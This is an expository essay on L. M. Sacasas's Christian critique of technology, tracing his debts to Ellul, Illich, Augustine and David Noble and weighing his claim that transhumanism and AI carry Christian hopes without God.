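# L. M. Sacasas on Christianity, hope and the religion of technology

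## Who Sacasas is and which Christian sources he uses

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology and the moral life. He is a Christian with a degree in theology, and he directs the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida. He has published most of his writing on his blog and later in his newsletter. Much of it is about ordinary things such as phones, cameras and social media. He also argues more broadly that modern technology, especially transhumanism and artificial intelligence, carries Christian hopes of perfection and immortality that are no longer tied to God.

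Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. Many transhumanists look forward to the Singularity, a predicted moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and transforms or replaces humanity. In *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, a post on his blog, Sacasas calls the inventor Ray Kurzweil the Singularity's "chief prophet" and says people often date it to 2045. Eschatology is teaching about the final end of history and of human beings. In Christianity it includes the resurrection of the body and a last judgment. Sacasas extends the word to technologists, using "techno-eschatological" to describe the roboticist Hans Moravec's vision of a civilization that spreads outward from the sun and turns lifeless matter into mind.

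Secularization usually means the decline of a religion's hold on a society, but it can also mean the survival of religious ideas in non-religious form, as when trust in Providence (God's guidance of history) becomes trust in progress. Sacasas's argument about technology depends on the second meaning. Religious hopes that have changed in this way can still shape a country where few people attend church, and he thinks the West relied more on technology as its churches lost influence.

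### From theology to technology

According to the Christian Study Center, Sacasas received a master's degree in 2002 from Reformed Theological Seminary, which is in the Protestant tradition of John Calvin, and later did doctoral work on technology and society at the University of Central Florida, focusing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. He never finished the dissertation. Alongside it, in late 2009, he began a blog that lasted ten years. He called it The Frailest Thing, after a remark by the seventeenth-century French mathematician and religious writer Blaise Pascal that only life stands between us and heaven or hell, and that life is "the frailest thing in the world". When he closed the blog, he gathered 100 posts into an e-book, a little over a tenth of the total by his count in *The Best of "The Frailest Thing"*.

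By then his main outlet was The Convivial Society, an email newsletter. In *Ivan Illich*, a December 2020 podcast episode, he told Madhu Suri Prakash and Dana Stuchul that the form suited him because a newsletter stays in the inbox, so the writer doesn't have to keep repeating himself to catch passing readers, and the reader can delete it or read it twice. According to the Christian think tank Cardus, he is working on his first book, *41 Questions: Technology and the Moral Life*.

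The Study Center is non-denominational and takes its statement of faith from scripture and the early creeds, but it invites people who do not share that faith to teach and argue there. Sacasas similarly writes for readers who may not share his faith. He told Prakash and Stuchul that his governing question is how to live well, and that readers will answer it according to their own culture or religion. His theology is therefore often a background premise, and readers have to work out which parts of an argument depend on it.

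Sacasas took his starting question from *The Way of the Modern World* by the sociologist Craig Gay, which he read as a theology student. As he told Zachary Davis, the editor of the magazine Wayfare, Gay asked why so many Christians profess a faith but live as "practical atheists", whose belief barely affects their daily lives. Gay looked for the answer in economic, political and technological structures, which form habits that conflict with what people say they believe. The problem may not be new. *Modernity thesis revisited*, a First Things piece that does not mention Sacasas, grants Gay that modern technology tempts people to act as if God did not exist. It treats this as ordinary worldliness, one temptation among many, though it also allows that technologies may enslave us. This objection weakens any claim that modern unbelief is unique, but it matters less to Sacasas, who needs only the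 narrower point that particular tools encourage particular habits. He was still working on the problem in 2023, when he wrote *Technoculture and the Plausibility of Unbelief*, a review of a book on the material roots of unbelief.

Gay's chapter on science and technology led him to Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian. Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1954) is about "technique", roughly the search for the most efficient method in every area of life. Sacasas draws from it the idea that the trouble may lie in an outlook and only secondarily in any machine. He saw this clearly in the historian Yuval Noah Harari's account of a trend towards treating death as an engineering problem. Someone who thinks of death that way has already adopted the outlook, even if no device ever comes of it. *Jacques Ellul, Prophet of the Tech Age*, in the magazine Plough, concedes that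 most philosophers of technology now dismiss Ellul in a sentence or two.

Sacasas takes a standard for judging tools from Ivan Illich, a Catholic priest and social critic. Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) describes convivial tools as those of human scale that people can master and that strengthen their ability to act together. Industrial tools, among which Illich counted schools and hospitals, leave people dependent on services they cannot provide for themselves, and neighbours stop caring for one another because an agency now does it. Sacasas saw an example during the pandemic, when parents at home with their children felt unable to teach them anything. The title of his newsletter pays homage to both Illich and Ellul, replacing Ellul's "technological" with Illich's "convivial".

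### Why tools are not neutral

Sacasas's starting premise is that tools change how their users see the world, even before the users decide to do anything. He thinks most people assume instead that a tool is inert and that only what somebody does with it matters morally. He begins with the proverb that to a person with a hammer everything looks like a nail. He told Davis that nobody holding a hammer goes around hitting everything, but that the weight at one end and the fit of the handle make the person see the surroundings as things they *could* hit.

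The camera is his better example. Once people carry one all the time, every walk and every meal becomes something they could photograph, and once the camera connects to Instagram, something they could post. Most importantly, the walk is different even if they never take a picture, and a theory that places all the moral weight on use can't explain that difference.

A defender of neutrality can reply that a stray thought about a nice shot harms nobody, and that anyone who notices it can let it go. Sacasas agrees that the walker has done nothing good or bad, but he is concerned about repetition. Belshaw's *Technological Liturgies* quotes a newsletter essay in which Sacasas proposes looking at the use of devices as a kind of liturgy, the set order of a church service, which forms people because they do it day after day. "Not neutral" therefore does not mean "bad". He once published a list of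 41 questions to ask about any technology, covering its effects on the self, the community and the natural world, to get people to notice how a tool was affecting them.

He has applied the premise to his own religious tradition. Protestants like to tell a story in which Martin Luther saw the promise of the printing press and used it to spread his message, and they conclude that churches should embrace new media. In *The Technological Origins of Protestantism* (2017), Sacasas objects that this story assumes print carried the message without changing it. Following the historian Diarmaid MacCulloch, he points out that Bibles had multiplied in the half century before 1517, and that lay readers had already taken up a more private and inward devotion. Print had helped create Luther's audience, and it went on to shape a religion centred on books and correct belief. According to an old Christian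 maxim, the law of prayer is the law of belief, so a change in how people worship will in time change what they believe. Here habits produce a faith, whereas Gay saw them emptying one of substance. The dates alone cannot prove that print had this influence, since a public that already wanted private devotion would also have bought more books. Sacasas admits that his account is a sketch of a more complicated history.

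Sacasas has gone further with AI, arguing in *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, a newsletter of June 2026, that it is an environment. People can put a tool down, but an environment works on them from inside while they think they are unchanged. He follows Illich's later view that the age of tools had given way to an age of systems, which nobody can stand outside. He admires Pope Leo's encyclical on AI but faults its argument that technology isn't neutral because it takes on the character of the people who make, fund, regulate and use it. Sacasas agrees with the philosopher Antón Barba-Kay that this is just what people mean when they call technology neutral, that good people will get good results from it. Sacasas thinks a device can reshape its users whatever anyone intended.

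The evidence he offers for this stronger claim is thin. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams there who use AI most carefully are the ones whose judgment is slipping, and that they now confuse safe choices with good ones. Sacasas himself calls this account anecdotal. A computer scientist told him something similar over lunch. He also cites a critique by Charley Johnson, which draws on two recent studies to argue that users can reject every suggestion a model makes and still end up somewhere they would not have reached alone.

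In the 41 questions, Sacasas assumes that attentive people can become decent critics of their own tools, but in the 2026 newsletter he calls care and intention "beside the point". He tries to resolve this tension by recommending asceticism, the disciplined training of perception, in place of vigilance during use. He borrows a reason from Pascal, who said that the Stoics' mistake was to suppose that people can always do what they can do once. The distinction seems real to me, though smaller than his rhetoric suggests, because taking up a discipline itself requires care and intention.

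Another objection comes from the historian Leo Marx, who held that technology as such "makes nothing happen" and that people who credit it with power over events are excusing themselves from political decisions. Sacasas quotes the passage with approval and agrees that the word "technology" hides responsibility, but he disagrees with Marx about how much agency material things have. He does not say exactly how much he thinks they have.

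### What he takes from Augustine

Augustine of Hippo (354–430), the North African bishop who wrote the *Confessions* and *The City of God*, is the oldest Christian author Sacasas applies to technology. He does this most prominently in *The Analog City and the Digital City*, an essay in The New Atlantis that began as the keynote lecture at a conference on American democracy and the internet (Sacasas, 2020). *The City of God* describes two communities that run through all of history, the faithful and the faithless. Sacasas proposes that Americans now belong to two other "cities": the Analog City, formed by print and then broadcasting, and the Digital City, formed by constant connection to the internet.

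Sacasas keeps three features of Augustine's picture of two cities. First, the citizens of both cities share one public space. In Augustine's day they walked the same roads, traded in the same markets and fought in the same army. Second, the two groups are nevertheless shaped by different affections and loyalties. Third, as one city grows, it changes the character of the shared space, as the growing Church changed the pagan empire. Sacasas uses this scheme to explain why familiar remedies fail. Fact-checking, for example, suits a world where information is scarce. When information is superabundant, people can find facts to support any view, and they begin to doubt that there is a truth to check against.

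Sacasas calls the analogy loose and says it "breaks down" because the Digital City is in most respects unlike the City of God and nobody's eternal destiny is at stake. It also doesn't fit his own example, in which he describes three reactions to fact-checking within himself: approval from the part of him that the Analog City formed, disbelief from the part that was beginning to understand the Digital City, and a shrug from the part that the Digital City was already reshaping. Augustine's citizens mix with one another, but each belongs in the end to one city, whereas Sacasas describes a single person divided between two. The essay draws its theory chiefly from Walter Ong and Neil Postman on media and from the philosopher Charles Taylor on the modern self. Augustine supplies only the frame, which a reader could remove without losing the argument about information.

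*Hole in Our Hearts*, a blog post from eight years earlier (2012), draws on Augustine much more heavily. It discusses the journalist Matt Honan's report from the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, in which Honan admitted to feeling an emptiness that made him crave new gadgets. Sacasas reads this as Augustine's restless heart, which finds no rest until it rests in God and meanwhile "loves all the wrong things". Kevin Kelly, a writer far more hopeful about technology, had agreed that inventions create new longings, but thought this endless discontent should be celebrated because it gave us most of what we like about being human.

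Sacasas concedes that discontent is productive, as when Cain built a city after being condemned to wander for killing his brother. But he replies that discontent is still misery, and that love, curiosity and wonder also set people to work. A non-Christian could accept that much, but the next step depends on Augustine. Sacasas argues that finding rest in God puts a person's other loves in order without extinguishing them, so people can enjoy the things they make even more once they stop expecting those things to fill an infinite gap. One reader objected in the comments that he knew of no permanent thing for the heart to rest in, and suggested that technology might be a vehicle towards the ultimate. Sacasas accepted that technology could be a vehicle but warned against mistaking it for the destination. He did not argue that the destination exists, so this part of his case gives someone who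 doubts it no reason to agree.

Sacasas soon revised this reading in *"Liking" and Loving*, citing the philosopher John Caputo, who thinks Augustine overflows with love and wants to know where to direct it. Caputo thinks it wrong to picture him as a man with a hole to fill, and Sacasas admitted that he had used the language Caputo warned against. He turned Augustine's question "what do I love when I love my God?" into one about Facebook: what do I like when I "Like"? He suggested that people online are perhaps looking for a self more than performing one they already have.

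Sacasas also mentions Augustine in the same blog's series on Christianity and the history of technology, where he reports a claim by the historian Lynn White. White claimed that Latin interpreters, beginning with Augustine, softened the apparent rebuke to busy Martha in Luke's gospel and so helped make the West friendlier to labour.

Sacasas draws on Augustine occasionally, but Augustine is not the foundation of his thought. Sacasas does not name him in *Toward a Technological Renewal* (2023) when listing the Christian writers whose wisdom he tries to apply, who are Ellul, Illich, Romano Guardini, Ong, Marshall McLuhan, Wendell Berry and Albert Borgmann. He also uses other sources on two subjects where one might expect Augustine. He quotes Pascal on the inability to sit still without a phone, and says in *Digital Asceticism and Pascalian Angst* that he "can't quite keep from echoing" Pascal's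 notes. On time and hurry, he turns to the Gospels, where Jesus declines to rush to the sick Lazarus. When Davis asked which religious commitments lie beneath his thinking, Sacasas named three doctrines: the goodness of creation, the incarnation (God's becoming human in Jesus) and the resurrection of the body.

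## David Noble's history of technology as a religious project

Sacasas takes much of his history from David Noble, a historian of technology who died in 2010. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), Noble argues that for about a thousand years people in the West have developed technology in the hope of recovering the perfection that Adam lost. He uses "the religion of technology" to mean the belief that technology can restore human perfection and bring transcendence. Seven chapters cover the period from the early Middle Ages to nineteenth-century America, and four more cover atomic weapons, space exploration, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering.

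Noble wanted readers to take the phrase "religion of technology" "literally and historically". In a passage that Sacasas quotes in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*, Noble says that Western technology and Christianity grew up together, and that religious belief still pervades engineering, even where engineers are unaware of it. He denies that he means only that technology inspires awe as religion does, or that it has become a secular religion with its own priests and rituals. Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, argues instead in Publishers Weekly's *A Humanist's View on Faith in Technology* that technology is a religion now. Epstein can support his claim with present resemblances between technology and religion, but Noble's requires evidence of historical descent, which historians can check.

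### From Augustine to Francis Bacon

Noble starts with the Christian doctrine of the fall, in which humanity lost its original perfection through Adam's sin. On his account, the early Church followed Augustine in thinking that technology could not help to restore it. In *Making God*, an essay on AI and religious expectation, Gorcenski quotes Noble as writing that in this view technology "had nothing whatsoever to do with transcendence" and even "signified the denial of transcendence".

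Noble is right that Augustine did not think the practical arts could save anyone. In *The City of God*, book XXII, chapter 24, Augustine separates the virtues, which God gives by grace and which lead to endless happiness, from arts such as weaving, building, farming and navigation. He says he is praising the mind that "adorns this mortal life", not the faith that leads to immortality. Two chapters earlier, he says that only Christ's grace can deliver people from the miseries of this life.

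But "denial" is too strong. Chapter 24 is a long list of the blessings God left in a fallen world, and the arts are prominent among them. Augustine calls human progress in the arts "stupefying". He admires medicines, musical instruments and astronomy, and takes even the invention of poisons and weapons as a sign of how richly God endowed the human mind. The list also includes the sea, the birds and the supply of food, and he calls all of it "the solace of the wretched and condemned". Augustine therefore thought that the arts console people without curing them, and that they are evidence of God's goodness. Noble describes a sharp reversal in the ninth century, but the later writers' views were closer to Augustine's than he suggests.

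Noble credits the reversal to John Scotus Erigena, a philosopher at the court of Charles the Bald. In his review for the Canadian Journal of Communication, Felix Stalder quotes Noble's summary of Erigena's new idea that these arts tied human beings to God and that practising them was "a means of salvation". Erigena reasoned that humanity originally had knowledge of the arts but that the fall had obscured it, so anyone who recovers an art recovers part of humanity's first likeness to God. In the twelfth century Hugh of St Victor, a canon in Paris, developed the same idea and included the mechanical arts in his classification of knowledge, though in the lowest place. Monastic life seemed to fit the theory. As Herzfeld notes in *Theology and Technology*, under the Rule of St Benedict the monk in charge of supplies must treat every utensil as if it were a sacred vessel of the altar.

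Erigena looked back to Eden, but Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot in Calabria, taught people to expect a new age soon. The Franciscan Roger Bacon combined the two ideas in the thirteenth century. According to Noble, Bacon thought that inventions would restore the lost likeness to God and help Christians withstand the Antichrist, and that their arrival was a sign that the kingdom was near.

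Noble follows the belief through the voyages of Columbus to Francis Bacon, the English statesman who made "the relief of man's estate" the aim of science. Sacasas explains in *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"* that this phrase had a theological meaning. The fall had damaged both the soul and the material conditions of life. Protestantism would deal with the spiritual damage and science with the material, and together they would restore creation.

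This is the most defensible part of Noble's history. Even the reviewer for The New York Review of Books, who rejects his main conclusion, agrees that science in this period had a strongly religious dimension and that belief in an orderly creation encouraged people to look for laws of nature. But the reviewer says Noble fails to distinguish the many Christians who expected Christ to return soon from the far fewer who expected the saints to rule the earth for a thousand years before the end. The difference matters because only the second group had a future on earth to build.

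### What the monks thought they were doing

Sacasas examined the medieval evidence in *Christianity and the History of Technology* (2012), a six-part series on his blog. He discusses Noble alongside Lynn White, who argued in a famous essay of the 1960s that Latin Christianity explains why Western technology advanced beyond its rivals. White thought that Christianity had rid nature of its spirits, so people could exploit it without caring how it felt. White later added evidence from art, noting that after about the year 1000, Western artists showed God as a builder and craftsman, which Eastern artists never did. In a ninth-century psalter, the ungodly sharpen a sword on a whetstone while the godly use a rotating grindstone with a crank, and White concluded that the artist thought God favoured better machines.

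Ellul had already argued nearly the opposite, that medieval Christianity held technique back because it was otherworldly and subjected every activity to moral judgment. In *The Restoration of Perfection* (1987), the historian George Ovitt found that medieval commentators on the six days of creation described God as a remote, transcendent creator as often as a craftsman, and tended to describe human beings as stewards of nature. Herzfeld reports a similar reading of Genesis by the biblical scholar Gerhard von Rad, who held that people have dominion only as God's representatives.

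Ovitt's findings about the monasteries are the hardest to reconcile with Noble's thesis. The Benedictines honoured labour because it made the labourer holier and helped to keep the community self-sufficient, not because of its output. They were willing to hand the work over to lay brothers or hired workers when they could, which they would hardly have done if they had thought their tools were restoring them to Adam's perfection. Ovitt thinks the West became enthusiastic about technology only after theologians had stopped supervising labour. Ironically, this happened through a reform movement inside the Church, which divided society into those who fought, those who worked and those who prayed. As Sacasas puts it, Christianity's main contribution may have been "its stepping out of the way".

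This undermines the assumption that working monks shared Erigena and Hugh's theory, though it doesn't change what the two men wrote. Sacasas complains that Noble borrows from White and Ovitt without telling readers that the two disagree. When he retells Noble's account of the Benedictines in *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"*, he adds a footnote saying that Ovitt's work should qualify it. He uses Ovitt again in *Innovation, Technology, and the Church (Part One)* to dispute a writer who treated innovation as the essence of monastic life.

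In the 2012 series, Sacasas severely criticizes the book as a whole. He says Noble collects as many plausible cases as he can, shifts between "faith" and "religion", and rarely says what caused what. He concludes that Noble has established a "religious veneer" on technology without explaining where it came from or what it does. Yet in *The World of Tomorrow 75 Years Later* (2014), Sacasas writes that Noble has "argued convincingly" that religious utopianism was integral to Western science from the late Middle Ages. He doesn't say there what had answered his earlier doubts.

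### From Bellamy to the World of Tomorrow

Noble's chief American example from the nineteenth century is Edward Bellamy, whose novel *Looking Backward* (1888) is about a man who falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 in a socialist utopia. The historian Howard Segal, whom Noble cites, lists the utopia's improved factories, electric lighting, pneumatic tubes and credit cards, and says that technology is critical to turning America "from living hell into a heaven on earth". Noble finds in Bellamy the old Christian promise of recovering lost perfection.

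Bellamy's Christianity is clear in *Christmas in the Year 2000*, where the citizens of his utopia keep Christmas as their "founder's day" because Christ gave them the key to their political and economic problems. But that key was a moral teaching, and the citizens celebrate their release from inequality rather than their machines. Bellamy could also be scathing about invention for its own sake. In a passage of *Equality* (1897) that Noble cites, he compares the craze for ever more inventions to medieval epidemics of "insane excitement". He also disliked the Chicago fair of 1893 and thought its underlying motive was "business, advertising with a view to individual money-making", according to World's Fair Chicago 1893's *Edward Bellamy Looks Backward to the 1893 World's Fair* (2024).

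Sacasas then turns to another fair, which opened in New York in 1939 with the theme "The World of Tomorrow" and drew 44 million visitors after a decade of economic depression. In *The World of Tomorrow, Inc.*, he argues that Noble concentrated on belief and theology and so overlooked practice and ritual. Visitors to earlier fairs had wandered as they pleased, and many missed the message. The two most popular exhibits of 1939 solved this problem by presenting the ideal city as a scale model and controlling how people saw it.

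One of them was Democracity, a model inside a huge sphere. Visitors looked down from two balconies for five and a half minutes while a narrator praised central planning and the lights imitated day and night. Then the model went dark, a recorded choir of a thousand voices sang, and films on the upper walls showed people of many professions marching together. The art historian Folke Kihlstedt thinks the designer, Henry Dreyfuss, modelled this finale on Jan van Eyck's Ghent Altarpiece, in which the saints converge from the four corners of the world on the altar of the Lamb. The other was Futurama, General Motors' miniature world of the future. Most nineteenth-century utopias, like Bellamy's, had been socialist, but in 1939 large companies presented themselves as the builders of the perfect city. Sacasas says they had "incorporated" the religion of technology.

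The essay adds to Noble's account and fits Sacasas's view that repeated practices form people more deeply than stated beliefs do. It also changes Noble's thesis, because Sacasas describes engineers as clergy and the fair as a revival meeting, the kind of comparison Noble said he did not mean. A choir and dimmed lights might show only that the designers understood theatre. The altarpiece would be a direct link to a Christian source, but Kihlstedt infers that link from the similarity between the two scenes.

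Sacasas also admits that the fair's influence is hard to measure, and he quotes the historian Warren Susman's remark that the public soon ignored the planners' careful arrangements. Even visitors who saw Democracity repeatedly got far less practice than a churchgoer gets in a year. The best evidence of an effect concerns roads. MIT Technology Review's *Technology as Hope* calls Futurama a marketing coup and reports the historian Robert Rydell's view that the enthusiasm it created helped push the federal government to build a national highway system. If Rydell is right, the exhibit changed what Americans wanted in a way that suited a carmaker.

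### Twentieth-century projects and Noble's warning

Noble's last four cases matter most for his argument about the present. Robert Oppenheimer code-named the first nuclear test "Trinity" under the influence of a John Donne poem, which Noble connects with the restoration of Adam's perfection. He compares the weapons scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory to monks. He finds in artificial intelligence a hope of freeing the immortal mind from the body, and in genetics a wish to return humanity to its condition before the fall. A speaker at a 1985 conference on mapping the human genome declared that scientists had "discovered the language in which God created life". In Trust's *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan* points out that, in Noble's account, these people all believed they were carrying out God's plan, not stealing his powers.

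Noble's best material comes from the space programme. Wernher von Braun, who designed rockets for the Nazis and then for the United States, became a born-again Christian. The first astronauts to travel to the moon read the opening of Genesis to listeners on earth, and Edwin Aldrin later took communion on the moon. President Nixon called the week of the Apollo 11 mission the greatest since the Creation. According to *Of God and the Machine*, a favourable review of Noble's book in the Los Angeles Times, the evangelist Billy Graham then reminded Nixon of three greater events: Christ's birth, crucifixion and resurrection. Graham did not object to the astronauts' prayers, but he ranked the moon landing below the events that Christians believe save them.

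Noble concludes that these technologies have failed to meet basic human needs because "they have never really been about meeting them". He argues that the technologists were trying to rise above such needs, and that only a select few were ever going to share in the result. Quoting another historian, he warns that people who look to technology for total salvation hope for something it cannot give, and risk "destroying the good life that is possible". His remedy is to separate technology from religion. Sacasas repeats the warning but disagrees with the diagnosis. He classes the religion of technology as a Christian heresy, so he objects to what it leaves out of Christianity.

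### Did religion drive the inventors?

Most historians would attribute the same projects to profit, rivalry between states, personal ambition and curiosity. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books accuses Noble of mistaking metaphors for motives. When a founder of the Human Genome Project spoke of a "vision of the grail", Noble took it as a sure sign that medieval Christianity still shapes Western minds. But NASA also named its missions Mercury and Apollo and its moon rocket Saturn, and nobody treats those names as evidence that its engineers believed in the Roman gods.

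That objection doesn't apply to Aldrin, who literally took communion. But his communion shows only what one astronaut believed, and the government had its own reasons for paying for the rocket. Noble had written about such reasons in earlier books. In *America by Design* (1977) he blamed corporate capitalism for the direction of American technology, and in *Forces of Production* (1984) he traced automated machine tools to the US Air Force. In *The Religion of Technology* he concedes that military and political pressure explains the vast spending on nuclear power, AI and spaceflight, and that drug companies financed genetic engineering. The reviewer complains that he never works out how this concession affects his thesis. Stalder finds the chapter on the atomic bomb the weakest of the four for a similar reason, because wartime planning left little room for any other motive.

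Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suggests in a review for Metanexus that Noble has the order backwards. People wanted better technology anyway, and in a Christian culture they had to justify it in Christian terms or risk accusations of worldliness or even magic. He points out that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new glass-making techniques all came before Joachim. These examples weaken Noble's argument less than they seem to, because his history begins with Erigena, three centuries before Joachim. Barnes's stronger objection is that Noble quotes religious engineers and biologists without showing what share of their colleagues agreed with them, or whether their funders did.

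Barnes expects inventors to drop religious justifications in less religious times. The AI researchers are an awkward case for him, since by Noble's account most were "professed agnostics or atheists", yet some talked about immortality. They are also a problem for Noble, who has to find religious motives in people who professed no religion. He writes that medieval myths fuelled genetic engineering "consciously or not", and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that claim. The New York Review's critic finds at least five meanings of "religion of technology" in the book, ranging from preparing the world for Christ's return to the purely secular idea that inventions make life easier. Almost any attempt to improve the world would confirm a thesis defined that broadly.

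Comparisons between countries offer a better test. Christian hopes about the millennium can't explain Japanese inventiveness or the Soviet space programme. A defender of Noble could answer that his subject is how the West acquired its passion for technology, and that other countries took it up later for their own purposes. The Los Angeles Times reviewer reads him this way and thinks he helps to explain why Europe, which was behind China in the year 1000, had moved ahead by the sixteenth century. But the New York Review's critic also makes a comparison within Europe. In the seventeenth century Francis Bacon's Puritan followers expected the millennium, while scientists in France and the Netherlands did not. If that belief was the driving force, the Puritans should have achieved much more in practice, and it is doubtful that they did.

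Noble's evidence is better at showing how some inventors understood their work than why the work happened. Religious hope may still have helped it get funding. The Los Angeles Times reviewer complains that the American public finances grand space projects with small returns because nobody can argue against hope. On that view, religious language matters because it wins support, whatever the engineers privately believe.

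In *Algorithms Who Art in Apps*, Sacasas makes the bolder argument that causes must be in proportion to their effects, so projects as large as spaceflight or AI may need a motive "akin to religious devotion". He asks whether Americans would have tried to reach the moon without the Cold War. They probably would not have, but fear of a rival state is one of the ordinary motives that Noble's critics have in mind. If that fear counts as akin to religious devotion, so does any motive strong enough to drive a project of that size.

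## Transhumanism and AI as Christian hopes without God

Sacasas argued that the religion of technology is a Christian heresy in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps*, a 2015 post on The Frailest Thing. He was replying to an Atlantic essay by Ian Bogost, who writes about computing and culture. Bogost suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "God" whenever people talk about algorithms, to see whether the sense changes. He thought it usually wouldn't, because people credit "the algorithm" with what software, machines and human workers did together, then treat the result as inevitable and the computer's output as scripture.

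Bogost saw this as a lapse from the Enlightenment's standards of reason. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had similarly complained that technical people reject the old religions and then re-create their superstitions. Sacasas agrees with both men about the harm but disputes their account of the history. Bogost and Lanier assume that religion is the opposite of reason, so they see religious talk about computers as a relapse. If Noble is right that Western technology never separated from religion, there was no purely rational period to relapse from.

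### From providence to progress

Sacasas argues that the Enlightenment kept three Christian ideas under new names. Providence became progress, heaven became utopia and grace became technology. In the Christian version, God directs history towards a heaven that lies beyond it, and people get there with the help of grace. In the later version, progress leads to a perfect society on earth, and science and technology take the place of grace. Drawing on Leo Marx, Sacasas adds that Americans had once valued better machinery because it served social goals, but by the late nineteenth century they were treating improvements in technology as the measure of progress itself.

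Sacasas admits that he is painting "with broad strokes", and some of the substitutions work better than others. Belief in progress can rest on a record of results. Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, that for most of history only half of all children lived to the age of 15, and that 96% do now. Someone who expects child mortality to keep falling is extrapolating from that record and needs no substitute for providence. Sacasas's description fits people who think progress is inexorable, since no record could guarantee that. Grace and technology match least well, because Christians receive grace as a gift that they cannot earn or control, whereas people build and sell technology. This mismatch is one of Sacasas's reasons for calling the result a heresy.

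### Heresy or fan fiction

Sacasas calls the religion of technology a heresy, a belief that keeps part of Christian teaching while denying other essential parts. He uses the word to be more exact than Bogost, who calls our thinking about algorithms "theological" without saying which theology he means. Sacasas says the religion of technology is Christian in hopes such as the survival of a conscious soul after the body dies. He then lists four ways it departs from Christian teaching but barely explains them.

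The list begins with the givenness of human nature, the idea that people receive their nature as a gift before they treat it as material to redesign. The second item is moral brokenness. Christians teach that people do wrong because their wills are disordered, which a longer life or a faster brain would not cure. Christians also believe that God saves human beings by grace, while believers in technology expect human beings to save themselves. Finally, Christians hope for the resurrection of the body, while many transhumanists would be glad to leave the body behind.

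Sacasas then offers another label, "(post-)Christian fan-fiction". Writers of fan fiction borrow the characters and plot of a story they love and take it somewhere new. Here the borrowed plot is the Christian hope, fulfilled by human ingenuity without God. This label fits better because most of the AI researchers Noble discusses professed no religion, and it is odd to call someone a heretic who never claimed to teach Christianity. But fan fiction can't be wrong about its source in the way a heresy can, so using the gentler label means losing the criticism. Calling these hopes a heresy preserves the criticism, but only for readers who already accept Christian teaching as the standard; an atheist can agree with all four points and feel no need to change anything.

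Sacasas adds that the religion of technology seems to have no last judgment. He connects this with Bogost's worry that people who treat technology as divine stop holding anyone responsible for it. But Greg Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds "threats of damnation" among the beliefs of the tech world. Roko's basilisk may be one. It is a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it could exist and did not help to build it. It is often treated as a joke, and The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* reports that Elon Musk and the musician Grimes met through one about it. The investor Marc Andreessen was serious, however, when his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 treated efforts to slow AI down as tantamount to murder. This judgment of sorts falls on people who delay the technology, while those who build it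 still don't have to answer for what it does, as Sacasas complained.

### Uploading and resurrection

Mind uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a machine, is the clearest test of the heresy label. Sacasas takes his examples from "The Immortal Mind", Noble's chapter on AI. Noble describes how researchers wanted to copy human thought, then to surpass it, and how some soon imagined an immortal mind that would leave the body and the human species behind.

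Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, called the brain a "meat machine" and the body a "teleoperator for the brain", and insisted that machinery could replace both. He thought that what mattered about life was mind, which he defined as "structure and subroutines", meaning programming. If he was right, a mind could move to new hardware and lose nothing important. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of the field, recounts that people in the 1980s imagined electronic circuits gradually replacing brain cells, with the same inputs and outputs, until the whole network was artificial. Crevier also argued that belief in survival after death, which he linked to the "Judeo-Christian tradition", is compatible with the idea that the mind emerges from physical processes, because a machine could provide the physical support. Noble commented, "Christ was resurrected in a new body; why not a machine?"

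Uploading keeps the hope that someone who would otherwise be dead will go on thinking, as the same person, in a form that does not decay. Crevier also thinks a mind needs something physical to live in, a point that popular talk of souls in heaven leaves out. But in Christian teaching, God raises the dead, transforms the bodies they had and reconciles them to himself. The uploaded person relies on engineers, leaves the old body behind as a disposable container and wakes up with the same vices as before.

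This comparison also shows a weakness in Sacasas's classification. His example of a Christian hope, a soul that stays conscious after the body dies, is not especially Christian, since Plato argued for it centuries before Christ. The resurrection of the body is much more distinctive, but Sacasas says the religion of technology denies it. So by his own analysis, uploading keeps only the hope that Christians share with many other people. Crevier's remark shows that he saw a connection with the Judeo-Christian tradition, but he may have noticed it after he had the idea.

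Moravec's vision is even further from resurrection. His civilization ends in "an eternity of pure cerebration", in which the universe might become one extended thinking entity. Christians expect particular people to rise, and it is hard to see where they would be in Moravec's universe. The computer designer Danny Hillis said he wanted to make a machine that would be proud of him, and that he wasn't much bothered if something better replaced us. He blamed our faults on history "from when we were animals", and Sacasas finds the past tense telling.

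The researchers were excited both by creating new minds and by the chance of living for ever, a mixture Sacasas describes as Frankenstein meeting Faust. Only the wish to live for ever has much to do with resurrection. Someone who wants to make a new mind is imitating God the creator, and may not expect to be saved.

### What AI reveals about modernity

In 2023 Sacasas reprinted much of the 2015 argument in *Apocalyptic AI*, a set of numbered notes and quotations in The Convivial Society. By "AI" he means the whole cultural idea, including the industry and the hopes and fears around it, more than any particular program. He adds that AI is apocalyptic in "exactly one narrow sense", that of the original Greek word, which means to uncover. He thinks AI is uncovering the end of the modern world without causing it.

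Sacasas argues that modernity was driven by two commitments, one to the individual person and the other to overcoming the limits of the human condition. The two can support each other for a long time, as when a new medicine gives somebody more years to live as he likes. They conflict once overcoming human limits means doing without the human being. He thinks modernity was always heading there, because the modern idea of a person was a bodiless mind exerting rational control over the material world. A superintelligence would be such a mind. He points out that the people most attached to this idea of a person now fear being overthrown by a machine that fits it.

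He gave a more ordinary example in May 2026, on a panel whose transcript appears in Comment, a Christian magazine. He said many students had spent years jumping through hoops to get into a good university and come out with a certificate. When a chatbot "falls out of the sky in their laps", they naturally use it, because the work already seemed like a formality to them. The chatbot exposed an existing problem in education.

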